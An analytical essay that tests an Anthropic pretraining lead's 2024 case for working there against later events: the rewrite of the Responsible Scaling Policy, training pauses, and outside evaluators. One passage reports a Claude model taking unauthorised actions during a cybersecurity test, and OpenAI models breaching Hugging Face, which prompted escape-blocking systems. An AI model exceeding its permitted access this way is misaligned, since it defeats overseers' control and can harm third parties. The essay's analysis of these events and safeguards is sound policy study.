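
### One more engineer

Even if Joseph is right that the world is better off with Anthropic in it, adding one more engineer to the company's pretraining team may not improve things further. Anthropic might already be close enough to the frontier to influence its rivals and give its safety researchers the models they need, in which case another engineer would mostly speed up development.

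Joseph accepted that people could think "on the margin", and that a new employee in such a role simply increases Anthropic's capabilities. He said they should ask whether the world would be on a better path if Anthropic had better models, and a worse one if its models were much worse. They could also ask what would have happened if it had not released Claude 3. These are better questions than what would happen if Anthropic disappeared, but he did not work through the answers. He gave general reasons for wanting better models, saying that they help safety researchers and give Anthropic influence over the field.

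Wiblin also asked whether there was any work at Anthropic that Joseph would be wary of doing. Joseph said there was none at the time. If he thought a project was bad for the world, he would write a document making his case and discuss it with the person responsible. He said opting out would not accomplish much, because "someone else will just do it."

That reply undermines some of his case. If a replacement would do the harmful work, a replacement would probably do much of the good work too. To justify taking the job, he needs to claim that he does it better or more carefully than the next candidate would. This is plausible for someone who built the team from five people, but harder to believe of the forty-first engineer. Mowshowitz's exception for Anthropic also depends on employees being ready to walk out, and Joseph thinks walking out is mostly pointless.

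### Why not pause?

Joseph understood the appeal of a pause, and said that training models you believe to be dangerous does raise the question of why you are doing it. His objection was that many companies would refuse to stop, because in 2024 the benefits of AI products were obvious and the catastrophic risks were not. The companies most worried about safety would be the ones that stopped, which would leave development to less careful ones. Wiblin had attributed a similar view to Paul Christiano in the Mowshowitz interview, that a general slowdown would be good but slowing down in one place or another might not achieve much.

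Joseph thought the time for a pause might come. He wanted the companies to be able to show that their models had catastrophic abilities and that their attempts to make the models safe had failed. They could then recommend that everyone else stop too. He expected this to persuade far more people, because he thought most people who rejected a pause did not believe the danger was real yet.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Mowshowitz agreed that a pause was almost impossible at the time, with practically no chance of everyone agreeing to one within six months. He still wanted people to campaign for it. He argued that governments in a crisis use blunt measures that have already been proposed, so someone has to work out how a pause would operate years before anyone needs it. Joseph's argument is about who would join a pause today, and it does not address this need to prepare for a later one.

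When Wiblin suggested that companies could coordinate to buy more time, Joseph said that people have to choose their actions in a world where most others will carry on as before. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a good reply, though he addresses it to the heads of AI companies. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances.

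A law that applied to every company would remove Joseph's problem with a pause. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill that did not include Amodei's ideas for pacing frontier development. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people take a draft bill as a statement of what the company is asking for.

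### Concentrating safety-minded people

Wiblin also raised the possibility of people worried about AI spreading themselves across all the leading companies. Joseph thought they would lose too much by splitting up. Five people working together can accomplish far more than five who cannot tell each other what they are doing, and who therefore repeat each other's work and never build trust. He gave a shared goal and mutual trust as his main reason for recommending Anthropic.

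The drawback is that the most dangerous model may come from somewhere else. Joseph pointed out that Anthropic publishes its safety research, and said a competent researcher can often reproduce a published AI paper in about a week. He hoped that regulation, or policies like Anthropic's, would give other companies a reason to use the results. But the Golden Gate Bridge paper left out details of the Claude model it studied, and publishing research doesn't put anyone inside a rival company to argue against a launch. Joseph's own move involved this trade-off, because OpenAI lost the close-knit group of colleagues that Anthropic gained.

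### How to judge a job offer

Joseph did not tell everyone to take capabilities jobs. He said they carry a real risk of speeding up something dangerous, and that people should think through how their work would affect the outcome when someone finally builds human-level AI. His advice comes down to four steps:

- Ask people at the company how their capabilities work leads to a better outcome, and decide whether you agree.
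- Ask its safety researchers, and safety researchers elsewhere, whether taking the job is a good idea.
- Use the company's track record and governance to judge whether it will really follow that plan over the next five years.
- Make a decision, then keep reconsidering it and asking for other people's opinions.

He also described an episode that had reassured him he was "maybe not doing evil". Before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, the project ran into serious trouble, and his team had nobody free for a critical piece of research. During a company retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, for help. Perez and most of his team spent the next two weeks on it. Joseph took this as a sign that the safety team also thought it critical for Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

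The story is good evidence of what those researchers believed, but they had already chosen to work at Anthropic, which is why Joseph's advice to ask outsiders matters. The story also shows most of a safety team spending two weeks finishing a product. Mowshowitz approved of safety jobs only if they did not turn into capabilities work.

Later testimony from people who joined or left is mixed. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, known for his reports on how AI might seek power or deceive its makers, announced that he was leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to join Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his new job as helping to design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. His move shows that someone who has studied the dangers closely can decide to join. But his job is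 much closer to the safety work that Mowshowitz accepts than to pretraining, so his example does little to settle the argument about Joseph's team.

Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety, Fortune (2026) reported. One resignation cannot show what a whole company is like, but it is the sort of evidence Joseph asks people to look for in his third step. By October 2026, Mowshowitz, who had been willing to make an exception for Anthropic, thought its safety culture was relatively strong but probably still inadequate. He concludes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

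### Using Claude to speed up pretraining

Anthropic's critics made their most public attack on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better versions of itself) while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center also says Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

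Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The number is weak evidence of whether Joseph is right, because the signatories include people who want AI to go much faster as well as people who want it to stop. Max Tegmark, who founded the institute that ranked Anthropic first for safety, also signed. His signature is consistent with that ranking, since a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe.

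The charge about self-improvement relates closely to Joseph's own work. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, joined Joseph's pretraining team to build a group that would use Claude to speed up pretraining research. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Joseph recalled finding the code models he studied at OpenAI "pretty scary" because of the potential for self-improvement. He also named models that greatly accelerate AI research as a possible trigger for ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined.

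Joseph argued in 2024 that a company could build such models once it had the right precautions in place. He never said that Anthropic should refuse to build them. Whether Karpathy's group fits that position depends on what had happened to those precautions by 2026.

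## What happened to the policy after the interview

Joseph told Wiblin he hoped to make the policy more concrete over time. Anthropic issued eight new versions between October 2024 and July 2026, and the policy became more specific in some ways, especially about what the company must publish. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave up the central promise of the version Joseph had defended, to stop if its precautions fell behind its models.

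### Small breaches, then the first ASL-3 model

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, less than five months after the interview was recorded. With it, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer, because it had no method that could predict the buffer with confidence.

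Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The last two still support Joseph's doubts, because his main reservation was weak elicitation and he had admitted that nobody really knew how wide the buffer was. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible. It extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six.

In version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

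On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on the ASL-3 precautions for the first time. Relaxing a standard a week before having to meet it gives a company some of the relief it would get from skipping the policy for one model, though the two are not the same.

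Anthropic's published plan for the precautions had four layers: access levels that vary by user, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring that sends suspicious conversations to a stronger model, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky has a stake in the answer, but his account is good support for Joseph's argument that a deadline tied to a launch makes a company take safety work seriously.

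The same episode, however, showed a weakness in Joseph's favourite feature of the policy, the separation between whether a model is dangerous and what to do if it is. An agreed response does not help much when the tests cannot settle whether it is needed. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

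### What version 3.0 removed

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February it replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The one exception was that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to act.

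Version 3.0 ended the commitment to stop regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, keeps the new structure.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, inadequate precautions | No training or release | Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and publishes its reasoning |
| Main standard | AI Safety Levels | A company plan, plus more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
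| Future safety work | Safeguards required at each threshold | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Competitors | Grounds for an exception | The reason for the new design |

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Some of its commitments also apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations.

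The company plan and the industry recommendations differ most clearly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that not even a leading state could make a catastrophe significantly more likely by stealing the model's weights. For itself, it promises only to work towards security against states. It commits to completing ambitious research projects on security, logging and analysing all critical AI development, and publishing the results for outside review.

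Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, led it. Under the policy's rules, the board was to make the decision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Two kinds of publication replaced the old promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal set in February 2026 to find ways past the company's weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027, expressed moderate confidence, and finished on 6 October. That goal was real and measurable, but another was only to launch some security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April.

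The other new publication is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses its models and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. Anthropic said these reports would quantify risk, which Joseph had resisted in 2024 because people would mistake a guess for a calculation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, still grades the dangers in words in its main headings, such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

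Anthropic had amended version 3 four times by July. In 3.1 it made explicit that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit. In 3.2 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In 3.3 it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In 3.4 it required that at least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, rather than all staff with regular clearance.

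It also refined the threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Effective compute would then grow 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not have that effect, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

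### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky's main argument is that the old policy created the wrong incentives for the next level, ASL-4. Staff generally understood it to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models became capable enough, and the company's leaders thought the models might reach that point within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so severely that it would have much the same effect. ASL-3 had focused people's efforts because it was hard but achievable, whereas ASL-4 was so daunting that they could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline stayed far away.

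He does not think Anthropic should pause alone in those circumstances. Its evidence would probably be too weak to show that the danger was high, so a pause would look like a false alarm, and rivals would carry on. He can imagine situations where stopping alone would be the best way to raise the alarm, but he does not want a rule that requires it. He also says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of these policies.

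The point about incentives is convincing, and it is almost exactly the dilemma Wiblin predicted in 2024. Karnofsky also concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had made commitments it could not back out of.

Kaplan denied in TIME that the change was a "U-turn". He can fairly say that Anthropic still wanted to reduce the same dangers and had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop alone, which had included an exception, so "U-turn" seems accurate on that point.

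Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In his view, the new policy contains only statements of intent, and Anthropic could use rivals' behaviour to excuse almost any risk. He still thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, because he thinks breaking a commitment openly is more honest than breaking it quietly later or changing it just before a release.

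He also notes that hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule just because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, called the old policy unworkable and thought abandoning it was right, but still wanted to hold Anthropic accountable for promising it. Habryka said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. His position is the most persuasive, because a company can be right to abandon a bad promise and still deserve less trust the next time it makes one, particularly if the first one helped it recruit staff and answer critics.

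### Two pauses in 2026

Anthropic paused some training six months after giving up its commitment to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that after two incidents it had disclosed in late July, the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Anthropic partly blamed its reinforcement learning environments.

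OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August, after its models breached the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic built a system to block a model's attempts to escape its test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Nolan describes the pause as a reaction to the incidents. By then, Anthropic's policy no longer committed it to stop on its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

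The second pause directly affected Joseph's part of the company. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

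The delay came with other measures. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety projects from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Customers kept access to existing models, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and that this period could grow.

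Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The example figures in version 3.4 allow a rough estimate of how much effective compute would grow in that time. At ninefold growth a year, it would increase by a factor of about 1.3 (9^(6/52) ≈ 1.29), and at 81-fold, by about 1.7. That is close to the worst-case margin of 1.5 in the 2023 policy, so the delay could restore roughly one such thin margin.

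It is less clear how much the pause set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage as usual. Kaplan's loss figures show that by November it had an internal model better than any it had released, so it had plenty to work on. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, and a third considered moving so many researchers to safety work a sacrifice in itself. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

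The evidence suggests that no policy required this delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral", and the passage announcing the delay does not mention the RSP.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article written by AI on a Swedish news site, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before the company went public. If that is correct, the part activated was most likely the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing that threshold would commit Anthropic to the security research, monitoring and publication described above, but not to a pause.

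### Who checks Anthropic's work now

In 2024 Joseph liked the idea of outside checks but thought nobody was yet qualified to carry them out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

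METR had already shown that it would publish unwelcome findings. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed help from AI was much of the reason. These findings resemble the research threshold but do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the threshold is based on progress in overall ability, compared with the fastest sustained progress made before AI contributed much to the research.

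These arrangements are a clear improvement on a company assessing itself. But METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and unlike a bank regulator, METR has no legal power to stop anything.

California and New York have written the idea of a published safety framework into state law, which supports Joseph's hope that regulators would learn from what companies tried first. There is no equivalent federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had passed by 4 December.

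ABC News reports that Amodei wants Congress, among other measures, to ban training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. Anthropic dropped a similar rule from its own policy in February, but the ban would apply to everyone. Dropping the rule and proposing the ban are consistent if the problem really is competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but still thinks that a safety-focused company at the front of the race encourages others to race.

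### Joseph's four answers against the record

Joseph's first answer was that the policy would be hard to break, because the board, the leadership and the staff would all have to go along. He was right in the narrow sense he meant. The breaches Anthropic has admitted were minor, and when the main commitment became a problem, the company publicly changed the text instead of ignoring it for one profitable model. But those obstacles did not protect the commitment itself, because a formal rewrite did not require his team to violate the policy. It remains untested whether they would refuse to train a model that violated it.

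Joseph also said that if Anthropic reached a level whose precautions it could not meet, it should pause and put all its effort into safety and security. This did not hold as a description of the company's commitments, because Anthropic removed the obligation before it came due. The delay to January does resemble what he described, including the work on security and the appeals to government. But a six-week delay is a much easier test than the years Karnofsky thought full compliance might take. ABC News reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

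Joseph's third answer has held up worst. He had called going ahead because of a less careful competitor "a last resort". In version 3.0, Anthropic gave competition as its reason for no longer promising to stop, while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not arisen. Anthropic has not announced that it is training a model it considers unacceptably dangerous because a rival would do so anyway, so the behaviour Joseph described is still untested, but the rule that was supposed to make it rare is gone.

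Finally, he said people should lose trust in Anthropic if it changed the policy in a way that everyone thought was silly and that added real risk. By that standard, version 3.0 was not a reason to lose trust, since even some harsh critics thought the old rule had to go. But the standard is a poor test, because Mowshowitz and Habryka both had good reasons to trust Anthropic less without thinking the change silly. Mowshowitz offered a better one in April 2026, when he promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself.
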